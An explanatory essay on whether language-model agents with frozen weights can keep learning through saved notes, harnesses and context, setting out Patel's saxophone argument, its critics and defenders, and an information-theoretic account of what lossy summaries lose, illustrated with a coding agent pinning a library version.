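# Can long-context language models keep learning through written notes? Lossy summaries and the role of the harness

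## Where a language model can keep what it learns

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model works towards a goal over many steps by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Developers usually train a model, release it, and leave it unchanged until a new version replaces it. Continual learning means that a model, like a person in a new job, gets better from experience after its release and keeps the improvement, whatever mechanism stores it.

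Developers work around the fact that the model itself doesn't change by letting it write down what it has found out, saving the text, and giving it the text next time. People disagree about how far this can go, and the answer depends on some details of how it works.

### What disappears when a session ends

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Those probabilities depend on two things. One is the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts; after release they normally stay as they are, and the usual term is frozen weights. The other is the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model.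 (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude.) With θ for the weights and c for the context, the model computes

P(next token | c, θ)

and the context window is the limit on c: the text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time.

If θ is frozen, the model's behaviour can change only through c, apart from randomness in choosing tokens. Changes in c can still alter behaviour a surprising amount. For example, if a model is shown a few customer complaints that a company has sorted into "urgent" and "routine" by its own unusual rule, it will often sort the next one by the same rule. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from what is in the context window, with the weights unchanged. When the examples are removed from the window, the model no longer follows the rule.

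A model loses the contents of its context window when a session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. *Data Management for Agentic Memory* (Li, Tian and Zhou, 2026) describes most existing agents as stateless, meaning that they handle each task or interaction in isolation. Agents can also lose information during a session, since command output piles up quickly. When an agent fills the window, developers must either cut the transcript or accept worse performance, according to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*.

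The education writer Stephen Downes thinks this is one of the biggest differences between language models and people. Downes (2026) argues in *What is agent memory?* that the weights in human memory never freeze and that "The model is the memory". He says people read and write as separate steps only when they use external aids such as sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. Whether or not the comparison is good neuroscience, it fairly describes a deployed model, which can use external notes but has frozen weights.

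### The weights, the harness and the stored context

In the April 2026 essay *Continual learning for AI agents*, Harrison Chase of the agent-software company LangChain complains that most discussions of continual learning consider only the model's weights. Chase says an agent can learn at three layers: the model, the harness and the context. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context at each step, runs its tools and stores its files. In Chase's example, the model is a version of Claude Sonnet, the harness is Claude Code, and the context layer consists of files that configure Claude Code for a particular user. These include CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and a folder of skills, which are written procedures that load when a task calls for them.

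Extending the formula above shows how the layers fit together. Let x be a new request and S the stored text from earlier sessions. The harness H selects from S, adds its own instructions, and produces the context c = H(S, x). Learning can change θ, H or S.

Changing θ requires more training. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the context window and is present in every session. But a model trained on new tasks tends to get worse at things it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which Chase regards as unsolved. Developers also tend to train one set of weights for all of an agent's users. Chase notes that a separate small add-on for each user is possible in theory but uncommon. So when an agent discovers a fact about one company's software, there is no quick way to add it to the weights.

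A change to H can be very reliable. If an agent keeps failing to run the tests, a developer can make the harness run them automatically after every edit. Anthropic likewise advises users that written instructions guide Claude's behaviour, but guaranteeing that an action is blocked requires a hook, which is code that the harness runs before the model's action goes ahead. Another agent can also propose changes to the harness's code after reading logs of past work.

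Changing S is the easiest of the three, since it only requires editing a file. An agent can do it during a task, or a separate job can go through recent sessions afterwards and extract what seems useful, which some developers call "dreaming". The file can belong to a single user, a team or an organisation. Letta, which builds agents with memory and so has a stake in the matter, argues that text is also easier to maintain than weights. People can compare two versions, go back to an earlier one or delete a line, and the text still works when a better model comes out, while anything trained into the old model's weights does not carry over. The drawback is that stored text has no effect until it enters the context window, where it takes up space that the task also needs.

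The line between harness and context is blurry because the same instruction can belong to either. "Run the tests before every commit" is part of the harness if it ships with the product, and part of the context if a team adds it to its own CLAUDE.md, but it may affect the model in the same way.

### A failing build, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose that on Monday a developer asks a coding agent to add an export button to an accounting program. The agent writes the code and starts the build, which turns source code into a working program. The build stops with an error inside a date-handling library that the agent has not touched. The agent clears the build cache and then reinstalls the library, but gets the same error each time. It then compares the installed packages with those of the last successful build and finds that the date library has moved from version 4.1 to 4.2, which needs a newer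 compiler than the project has. The agent goes back to 4.1, and the build passes. Before the session ends, the agent adds a line to its notes file: "Keep the date library at 4.1; 4.2 breaks the build."

On Thursday the developer asks the agent to update all the project's old packages. The new session uses the same weights, and at first its context contains nothing from Monday. The harness then loads the notes file. The agent updates every package except the date library, and the build passes the first time.

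The line in the file is a note, which is text that a model writes for its own later use and that remains after the session ends. The agent wrote it on Monday without knowing what Thursday's task would be.

The harness could instead have kept Monday's full log, an unsummarised record of what the agent saw, did and was told. (Developers also call this a "transcript" or "trace".) On Thursday the agent would then search the log, which still contains the compiler requirement and the two failed fixes that the note leaves out. The agent would choose what matters when it already knows the task, but it would have to think of searching for trouble with a date library before it had any. This kind of search resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the context, and the same search software may do both jobs. *Memory in the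 LLM Era* (2026) distinguishes the two by their material. Memory holds what came out of the agent's own interactions and changes as they go on, while retrieval-augmented generation supplies factual evidence from outside collections.

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the same task can continue in a fresh context. Because the model writes the summary, compaction is easy to mistake for note-taking. If Monday's session had run long, the harness might have compacted it with the export button half finished. The summary would probably have mentioned the date library, since the remaining work depended on it, but nothing in the procedure would have carried the summary over to Thursday once the button was done. Harnesses can also free space with a blunter method that Anthropic calls tool-result clearing. They drop old command output that the agent could fetch again and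 keep only the fact that it ran the command.

Finally, a weight update would have used Monday's log as training data. Thursday's agent would have had a different θ and no file to read. The developer would also have had no file to check for what the agent had learned.

### Why Anthropic's definition of memory is narrower

*The components of agent memory* (2026), which Anthropic published in November 2026, describes how the company designs memory for Claude. It uses "memory" to mean knowledge that Claude gains from experience, as explained in 机器之心's Chinese report on the article, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The definition excludes weight changes, in-context learning and compaction. Park's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), highlights that the knowledge must be in a form the agent can read later and must survive a change of session.

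Those conditions exclude in-context learning, compaction and weight changes. In-context learning ends with the conversation. Compaction produces text, but its purpose is to continue work already under way. A weight change lasts longer than either, but it leaves no text that an agent could look up, check against the log and correct. An engineer can lay out and maintain what remains, which Park lists as transcripts, notes, linked pages that organise the notes by subject, and a short text that the harness supplies at the start of every session.

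This distinction is sensible for designing a product, but it should not serve as a definition of learning. An agent whose weights improved every week from its own work would be learning continually, even with no memory in Anthropic's sense. Having memory in that sense doesn't guarantee learning either, since an agent could store a thousand useless notes. Compaction also has the same main risk as note-taking. In both, the model shortens the record before it knows what it will need, so evidence about what one loses is relevant to the other.

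### Where the cycle can break

Thursday went well because five steps went well: noticing, writing, storing, finding and applying.

On Monday the agent had to notice that it had learned something worth keeping. Every note is a guess about what will be useful later, a point that 机器之心 takes from Anthropic's experiments with Claude's memory, and an agent that regards the build error as a passing nuisance won't write one. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson. If it had reinstalled the packages and changed the version at the same time, it might have recorded the reinstallation as the fix.

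The next step is writing the note, and Monday's note leaves out the compiler. If the team installed a newer compiler in the spring, version 4.2 would work, but an agent following the note would still keep the project at 4.1 because the note doesn't show that the reason no longer applies. *Episodic memory for coding agents* (Dolezal, 2026) describes a similar one-line note, which gives the right command for running a project's tests but doesn't mention the database that the ordinary command could not reach. Dolezal, who writes for a company selling knowledge tools for agents, recommends linking each lesson to the episode behind it. The link only works while the record of that episode exists, and by default Claude Code may delete transcripts after 30 days while keeping the notes.

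Where notes are stored determines which agents can use them. Claude Code keeps the model's own notes separately for each repository, the folder that holds one project's code, so an agent working on a related project that uses the same date library would not find those notes.

Even in the right folder, a note may never reach the model. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes at the start of a session. If Monday's lesson is on line 240, the agent sees it only if it reads further, which it has little reason to do. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks its memory directory before it starts a task, so the difficulty is picking the right file. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, treats finding information as a separate requirement because having it somewhere in memory is not enough.

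Last, the agent has to apply what it reads. Claude treats loaded notes as context and may not follow them. Anthropic warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably and that, when two rules conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. The opposite failure is to follow a mistaken or outdated note exactly, session after session.

All five steps have to succeed, so small weaknesses add up. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole cycle would work about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This figure is only an illustration, because the steps aren't really independent (a clear note is easier both to find and to apply). When the agent breaks the build again on Thursday, the cause is hard to diagnose because a failure at any step looks the same from the outside. The fault could lie with the model, which is mostly responsible for noticing, writing and applying,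 or with the harness, which is responsible for storing and much of the finding.

### What would count as learning

A build that passes on Thursday does not show that the agent learned anything on Monday, because a capable agent might have spotted the compiler problem without the note. Lorica points out that an agent can complete nearly all its tasks without improving, and proposes comparing it with an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. If the wiped copy updates the packages just as accurately, at the same cost and with no more help from people, the note did not help. If the agent with the note does better, and still does a month later, it has learned from experience in the sense that matters here.

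An agent can get better at tasks it has met before, which is memorisation, or at new ones, which is generalisation. Thursday's improvement was close to pure memorisation, because the project, the library and the problem were the same as on Monday. If a build in a different project failed a week later inside a graphics library that nobody had touched, the note about the date library would be no use. An agent that had learned on Monday to compare package versions first would find the cause in a minute.

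Memorisation is valuable when work repeats, as much office work and programming does. But when people call a colleague experienced, they usually mean that the colleague can generalise. A note can at least describe a general habit, such as "When a build breaks in code nobody has touched, compare package versions with the last good build before trying anything else." Reading that note may not give an agent the skill, though. Critics say it doesn't, and compare the method to learning the saxophone from written instructions.

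## The argument that written notes cannot replace practice

The saxophone comparison comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel (2025) reports that by June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show by tidying up automatic transcripts, picking out clips worth posting and writing essays with him a passage at a time. These tasks begin and end with text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more disappointed that the models never got better at working for him, while his human editors had become extremely good.

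Patel compares each new session with a model to a new saxophone student. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening to the sound and adjusting. In Patel's imagined alternative, a student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. When that student fails, the teacher refines the instructions for a third. Patel thinks nobody would ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

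In August 2026, Patel retold the story in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* with an endless line of students who write the notes themselves. He claimed that no text they could produce together would let a later student play well on the first try.

### The premises behind the saxophone

Patel argues from examples and never lists his premises, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

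1. People become good at a job mainly through practice: they try things, notice what went wrong and make small corrections.
2. Words cannot carry much of what practice teaches. Someone who reads the description does not gain the ability.
3. A model with frozen weights carries only words from one session to the next.
4. Therefore, notes cannot give a model much of what an employee gains from experience.

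If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Patel also thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because a system that cannot build up an understanding of a firm cannot replace the people who work there. This follows only if we also assume that the models did not already have the abilities those jobs require.

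### How much depends on practice

People clearly learn their jobs by doing them. Speaking to Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called Patel's advocacy of continual learning "important and correct". Sutskever pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning instead. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours with nobody scoring each manoeuvre, because she can sense from the start how badly she is doing. Sutskever suggested that even a superintelligence might begin like a brilliant 15-year-old, then go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

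That supports only the first premise. Sutskever was explaining why people learn so quickly and reliably, and did not discuss whether a model could get the same benefit from notes.

It is less clear how much the inability to learn on the job holds models back. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel in 2025 that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In software engineering, he said, models could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad at working as agents or got confused. This was a good objection at the time, but it gets weaker as models improve, because when they fail less often from confusion, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from not knowing the job.

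Patel's own ratings fit that pattern. By February 2026 he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, but he still could not help them improve as he would an employee.

### What words can carry

Philosophers use Michael Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is a standard example. A cyclist who starts to tip to the right steers to the right, but most cyclists don't know they do this, so they could not write it down. Even when somebody does write it down, a beginner who reads it will still fall off.

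The saxophone example has both problems, but Patel's main programming example has neither. He and Claude Code would work out an optimisation together, and after compaction Claude Code would often reverse it because the summary left out the reason for the change, just as Monday's note about the date library left out the compiler requirement. One sentence would have been enough to record the reason. A better summary would fix this problem, but better wording would not teach a beginner to play the saxophone.

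A lot of work depends more on facts that can be written down than on practice. A chemist records the quantities, the temperature, and which procedures worked or failed, so a colleague who reads that a reaction failed at 60 degrees doesn't need to repeat it. Offices also rely on facts like which client wants invoices in German, who has to approve a refund, and which supplier's spreadsheet always has an error in the third column. A new employee may take months to learn these facts, but mostly because nobody has written them down.

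Taste and perception are harder to classify. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this task. Patel thought this missed the point because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains a hundred small judgements like this one, so building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. He argues that people are valuable because they can learn such things from a few remarks and some experience.

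Written rules probably would not teach anyone to recognise a macrophage, but examples might, and a harness can store examples as easily as rules. Patel describes a similar case from writing essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs are bad, but it starts to make good suggestions after he rewrites one from scratch and shows it his version. He complains that this "subtle understanding" of his style is gone by the end of the session.

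But this was in-context learning, so everything the model had learned about Patel's style came from the outline, the bad drafts and his rewrites. If the harness loaded exactly the same text the next morning, the model would imitate him just as well. We can't reload a human editor's experience this way. So text can preserve everything a frozen model learns in a session, although that text may have to be long.

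For models, the second premise changes from the claim that words cannot convey the lesson to the claim that summaries cannot convey it, or that the full record is too long to use. Either may well be true. The point about reloading shows only that the lessons a model learns in context are not tacit in Polanyi's sense. It does not show that a model could learn, over any number of sessions, what an editor learns from six months of work.

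### More than words, and more than one attempt

The premise that a frozen model carries only words between sessions is close to true by definition, as long as "words" includes code. An agent that has worked out how to convert a difficult file format can save a program that does the conversion. In the next session, the model can run that program without understanding the format. In the saxophone analogy, a student would leave the next one a machine that plays the hard passage.

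Each student in Patel's 2025 story also gets only one attempt, while a coding agent usually gets many. It can read the notes, make a change, run the tests and try again when they fail, repeating this twenty times before a person looks at the result. Real saxophone students also use written material this way when they play through a book of exercises. A fairer version of the story would let each student read the notes and then practise for an afternoon. Each student's progress would still be lost when they left, and the next would have to repeat much of the practice, but the notes could shorten it.

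### Whether the reader is a beginner

In both versions of the story, the students have never played the saxophone. Suppose instead that a professional saxophonist falls ill and another professional takes over on the day of the concert. The substitute finds pencil marks on the sheet music: use the side fingering for B flat in bar 12, slow down before the repeat, wait for the singer. With these marks, the substitute can play the concert that evening. They supply what a saxophonist needs to know about this particular performance, but they don't explain how to play the saxophone, so a child who had never played could not use them.

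Which of the two a model resembles will depend on the task. Patel accepts that models may start out better than the average person at many tasks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* uses a comparison that fits this better than the saxophone does. In the film *Memento*, Leonard cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He can still drive, argue and follow a lead, since he learned to do those things before his injury. (The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because Leonard's notes also lead him badly astray.)

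Programming is the clearest case of a model doing skilled work by reading. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model was unfamiliar with their code or had not spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that programming was special because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that, if so, a model can get everything it needs by reading, including what a new employee would take six months to learn.

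Amodei seems to be right about programming, but the implications are less clear for other jobs, where much of what matters was said in meetings or never said at all. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the problem is a shortage of records, not a defect in the models, so he calls continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He doesn't know of anyone who has put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can easily read. All his own writing for the newsletter would come to about 500,000 tokens, which already fits in some context windows, but he had never tried loading it.

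The pencil marks help the substitute choose among techniques she already knows. If the concert called for one she had never learned, the marks would be as useless to her as to the child. An experienced video editor probably has both facts about what this host dislikes and an eye for the right moment that the editor lacked six months earlier. Nobody in this debate has measured how much of the editor's knowledge is of each kind.

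### Whether a frozen model can understand something new

Some critics also argue that notes would not be enough even for an expert reader if the subject were new enough, because a model with frozen weights can build up only a limited amount of new understanding.

The critics' standard for learning is a system such as AlphaZero, a 2017 program that began with random moves and became an expert at board games by playing against itself and adjusting its weights. It had no experts to copy, and it built on what it had already learned. Human careers are similar, and the critics say that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

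The argument begins with a thought experiment in which developers train a transformer, the design underlying language models, to predict another program's moves while that program learns an Atari game over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights. It may play as well as the other program did at any stage it observed. But to keep improving as the other program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. The critics accept that a transformer can imitate a few such changes, but they do not believe it can imitate millions.

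They then extend the argument to text with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers train a model on data from which they have removed every trace of the subject, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Could the model answer hard questions that go beyond the books? The critics predict that it could not, for the following reasons:

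- Most sentences in the textbooks connect one unfamiliar concept to another, so the model has to understand some concepts before it can understand others.
- To produce a token, the model passes the context through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these steps it can take in one pass.
- For the next token it makes another pass with the same weights, so the textbooks are as unfamiliar as before.
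- Any notes it has written are simply more text of the same kind.

A student who spends months with the same books, by contrast, can understand her notes when she goes back to them because her brain has changed as she read.

Defenders of notes object that a model can work over many passes, writing tokens and reading them back. It can therefore leave itself a reminder about where to look first when a certain kind of bug appears. Critics answer that a model with notes can do anything in a trivial sense, because it could follow the instructions of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can in principle run any program. But it could do so without understanding what the program was for, and they say that in realistic cases understanding has to be in the weights.

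The defenders' best response is that writing gets around the limit on layers. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a clear explanation, and later passes can start from that explanation instead of repeating the work. Developers could also train models to write explanations that they absorb quickly. The critics point out that a good textbook already consists of clear explanations.

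This disagreement is difficult to settle by argument. The number of layers does limit what a model can do in one pass, but the critics' case also depends on the claim that no explanation can condense several steps of understanding into a form that one pass can use. The defenders rely on abilities that training might or might not produce. The linear algebra experiment would be good evidence, but nobody had run it when the critics made their prediction.

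Even if it is correct, the argument also covers fewer cases than Patel's, because it applies only to concepts far from anything in the training data. Someone who maintains accounting software or edits interviews seldom needs a concept that no one has written about. Notes could therefore be good enough for most jobs even if they were useless for founding a new branch of mathematics.

### The case that notes are enough

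In the optimistic proposal, a model finishes a task with several novels' worth of information in its context window. It then writes a few short memories, which the harness loads in every later session, and longer documentation, which stays on disk until a session needs it. Existing products already work roughly this way.

A rough calculation suggests that the context window has enough room for notes. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens remain. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each would fill that space in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, because most notes point to the documentation, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. On this view, notes hold the facts about a particular job, and any increase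 in general intelligence comes from new releases.

Supporters of written notes admit that current memory systems often disappoint. Some models, for example, bring up old notes in conversations where they are irrelevant. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned in the session from what it already knew from its weights, because a fresh copy of itself would know only the latter. It also has to predict how the copy will react to the note. Supporters expect models to get better at this because developers can train them by rewarding notes that help later sessions.

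This plan is convincing if people mainly learn information on the job, but Patel denies that they do. The calculation about space does not refute his objection, because it shows that 500,000 tokens of notes would fit but not that they would contain what an experienced employee knows.

Amodei's case relies more on the context window than on notes. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he answered Patel's criticism with an analogy from biology, saying that a Nobel prize winner who could not absorb new information would be at a disadvantage, but ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He thus accepts much of Patel's conclusion but denies that it matters very much. Amodei added that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in machine learning prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He thought this would fill many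 of the gaps, but not all.

In the interview with Patel seven months later, Amodei said in-context learning is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought this, together with the very broad knowledge models get from training, might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was not certain, and he said Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job. He heads a company that sells frozen models, so he has an obvious interest in arguing that they are nearly sufficient.

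Amodei also explained how an AI might do the video editor's job. It would look at Patel's earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. It would reconstruct the context for each job instead of remembering it, which could work well where past decisions left good records. Patel replied that people report worse performance as contexts get very long. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem.

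### How the forecasts have changed

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he would give even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the necessary research.

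In his December 2025 essay, Patel changed his forecast of how continual learning would develop more than his forecast of when. In June he had predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once someone solved it. By December he expected gradual progress, as with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He thought companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026 and that it would count as real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

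Others were more optimistic. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that there was about an even chance of an AI matching Patel's six-month editor within one to three years.

Patel had not changed his mind about notes by August 2026, when he still described continual learning as a future development. He said that AI systems could not do whole jobs as competently as people if they could only write text files from one session to the next. In November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he expected superintelligence by 2030 but still thought that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. These positions are compatible, since someone can expect AI to learn like a person within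 a few years, but by some means other than notes.

### What experiments have to decide

The premise that people learn through practice needs no new experiment, and the premise that frozen models carry only text and code between sessions describes how the systems work. Nearly everything turns on the claim that words cannot carry much of what practice teaches. The saxophone shows that this is true of one skill and one kind of reader. Whether it is true of models at work is an empirical matter, and it breaks down into several questions:

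- When a model performs worse with a summary than with the full record, did the summary leave out something that could have gone into a sentence, or does the lesson resist summary altogether?
- Does an agent with notes do better than an identical agent whose memory is wiped, and does the advantage extend to tasks it has never met?
- Does the advantage keep growing over hundreds of tasks, as an employee's does over months, or does it level off once the notes contain the obvious facts?
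- Can notes help a model do something that it could not do at all before, or do they only help it choose among things it can already do?

Patel's argument implies that the benefit of notes should plateau early and transfer little to new tasks, especially outside programming. If notes are enough, the benefit should keep growing as the agent gains experience and appear in jobs that have no codebase to read.

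## What it means for a summary to lose information

An agent may do worse with a summary than with the full record because the summary lost information, because it contains a mistake, or because the agent never opened it. Information theory defines loss exactly, which helps to separate these cases. Under this definition, a summary can be very short without losing anything that matters.

### A summary cannot add information

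Let H be the full record of an agent's work, S a summary that a model writes from H, and Y the correct answer to a question that comes up later. The mutual information I(H;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which reading H reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the writer works only from H, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(H;Y)

By the data-processing inequality, a summary never carries more information about the answer than the record it was written from. Anyone who has the record could write the summary, so they can work out everything that a reader of the summary could. Likewise, if a model writes a second summary of its notes from the first, without going back to the record, it can't recover the information that the first one lost.

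A model may also put some knowledge from its training into a note. This doesn't get around the inequality, because a later session with the same frozen weights already has that knowledge. Running another test does add information, but the result then becomes part of the record.

Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, uses the inequality to argue against memory systems that turn conversations into lists of facts before anyone has asked a question. At best, this extraction keeps the information that later questions will need. Wang concedes that raw records are not enough by themselves, since something still has to select the part that fits in the context window.

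### Sufficient summaries

A summary S is sufficient for a class of questions if, for every question in the class, it contains as much information about the answer Y as the full record H does, so that I(S;Y) = I(H;Y). An ideal reader can then answer those questions as well from the summary as from the full record.

Monday's note about the failing build ("Keep the date library at 4.1; 4.2 breaks the build") leaves out nearly everything that happened in the session. It is still enough to answer "Which version should I install on Thursday?" but not "Can we move to 4.2 now that we have a newer compiler?"

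The length of a summary is a poor guide to how much information it has lost. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) studies logs of permissions that administrators grant, withdraw and restore. Its benchmark has six services and four resources, which makes 24 pairs. To decide whether a service may act now, a reader needs only the current status of each pair and some facts about groups and maintenance windows. The log can grow from ten lines to a million while this list stays about the same size. But a reader couldn't use the list to find out how often a permission had changed in March.

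A short summary is usually not enough for every question. de Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, proves that, for data with finitely many possible values, a summary supports every later decision as well as the data only if it is sufficient in the statistical sense. If every possible data set shifts the odds among the competing explanations differently, no two data sets can share a sufficient summary, so the summary can only relabel the data. Summaries can be shorter when the range of later decisions is narrower or when small errors are acceptable.

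*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives a rule for what an agent can forget. For a given question, two histories can share one memory if a single action is close to the best choice in both. For example, version 4.2 might have failed because the compiler was old or because the library had a bug. The agent should stay at 4.1 for now in either case, so it can forget the cause. Once the team installs a new compiler, the agent needs to know the cause, because it should try 4.2 again if the old compiler was the problem but stay at 4.1 if the library had a bug.

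### A verdict and four counts

Suppose an agent has tried two methods for repairing a damaged file. Method A succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and method B in 1 of 2. One note contains only the words "A is better", while another records the number of successes and trials for each method. In later sessions, the agent tries B three more times, and it succeeds each time.

To compare the methods, we assume that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any trials (a uniform prior). The estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is then (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

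| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials when the agent writes the note | 7 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Estimate | 8/12 = 0.667 | 2/4 = 0.500 |
| Trials after B's three successes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Estimate | 8/12 = 0.667 | 5/7 = 0.714 |

After B succeeds three times, an agent that has the counts switches to B. An agent that has only the verdict "A is better" knows about the same three successes but has no basis for switching, because the verdict would also have been right if A had succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. A's estimated success rate would then be 0.98, and the agent should stay with A.

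The agent chose the right method at the time, but its verdict was firmer than the evidence justified. With the same prior, the probability that A had the higher true success rate was only about 73% when the agent wrote the note, and B's later successes lower it to about 39%.

In control theory, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) lists, among the properties that make a compressed state adequate, that one can compute the next state from the current one and the new observation. If B succeeds in three more trials, an agent that kept the counts can add three to both B's successes and its trials, but an agent that kept only the verdict has no totals to update.

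The counts are also a summary, since they leave out the order of the trials. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) proves that the number of trials and the total reward for each option are sufficient in a broad class of trial-and-error problems, which includes simple successes and failures. But this assumes that each option's success rate stays the same. If A's three failures were its most recent trials, all after a software update, A may no longer work at all, and the counts don't show this. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on an assumption about how the world works, which the writer may have got wrong.

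### Length against error

A summary shorter than the shortest sufficient one will cause some errors. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, studies the lowest error (distortion) that any method can achieve at each length (rate). *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) applies the theory to agent memory, where the goal is to choose the summary that gives the smallest expected loss on later tasks within a fixed size.

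For example, an agent might see eight unrelated yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, and later be asked about one of them at random. If it stores k of the facts and guesses the rest, it will be wrong with probability (8 − k)/16, which is 0 if it stores all eight, 25% if it stores four and 50% if it stores none. Clever codes can do better. On very long lists, half a bit per fact is enough to bring the error down to about 11% instead of 25%, but notes in such a code would be hard to read. In real work, some facts matter far more often than others and many repeat each other, so the first few sentences of a good note should prevent more errors than the next few.

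Colaco and Lahjouji also derive a floor on the error. Let U be the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone reads the summary, let R be the size of the summary in bits, and let N be the number of possible answers. Then

P(error) ≥ (U − R − 1) / log₂ N

If a bug is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 files, U is 10 bits. An agent working from a four-bit summary will name the wrong file at least half the time, and no model or harness can do better than that without going back to the record. The actual error rate is much higher, because four bits only narrow the search to 64 files.

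Both calculations assume that the writer knows roughly what people will ask. The central difficulty is that an agent writing notes often doesn't. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits a writer needs for a list of eight such facts. A writer who must finish before learning which fact will be needed has to store all eight bits to guarantee no errors. A writer who hears the question first and can still read the record needs one bit, the answer. On Thursday, an agent that relies on Monday's note is in the first position, while an agent that searches Monday's log is in the second.

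Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a summary written without knowing the question needs as many extra bits as it takes to name the question. With eight equally likely questions that would be three bits, but the gap in this example is seven, so their estimate cannot hold in general. They argue more convincingly that very different memory systems all fail because they select what to keep before the question arrives and cannot undo the selection.

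Sometimes we can't say which of two notes is better. Lin and colleagues imagine a memory with room for only one of two unrelated facts. If we know only that the chance of the agent needing the first fact is between 20% and 80%, either fact could be the better one to keep.

Collecting evidence is also harder when the question comes later. De Heide considers m unrelated yes-or-no questions, each of which takes repeated noisy measurements to answer. If someone picks one question only after the measuring has stopped, it takes on average exactly m times as many measurements as a single question would. Fewer are needed if one measurement is informative about several questions.

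### Five ways for notes to fail

Monday's note could have let the agent down in at least five ways:

| Failure | How it could have happened with the failing build | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | The note omits that 4.2 needs a newer compiler | More room, or better choices about what to keep |
| Over-generalising | The note reads "Never update the date library" | Keeping the conditions and the strength of the evidence |
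| Recording something false | The note credits the reinstallation with fixing the build | Checking the note against a test or the log |
| Failing to find the note | The right note is on line 240 and never loads | A better index or search |
| Never having understood | The build passes after several changes at once, and the agent can't tell which one worked | More experiments, or a better model |

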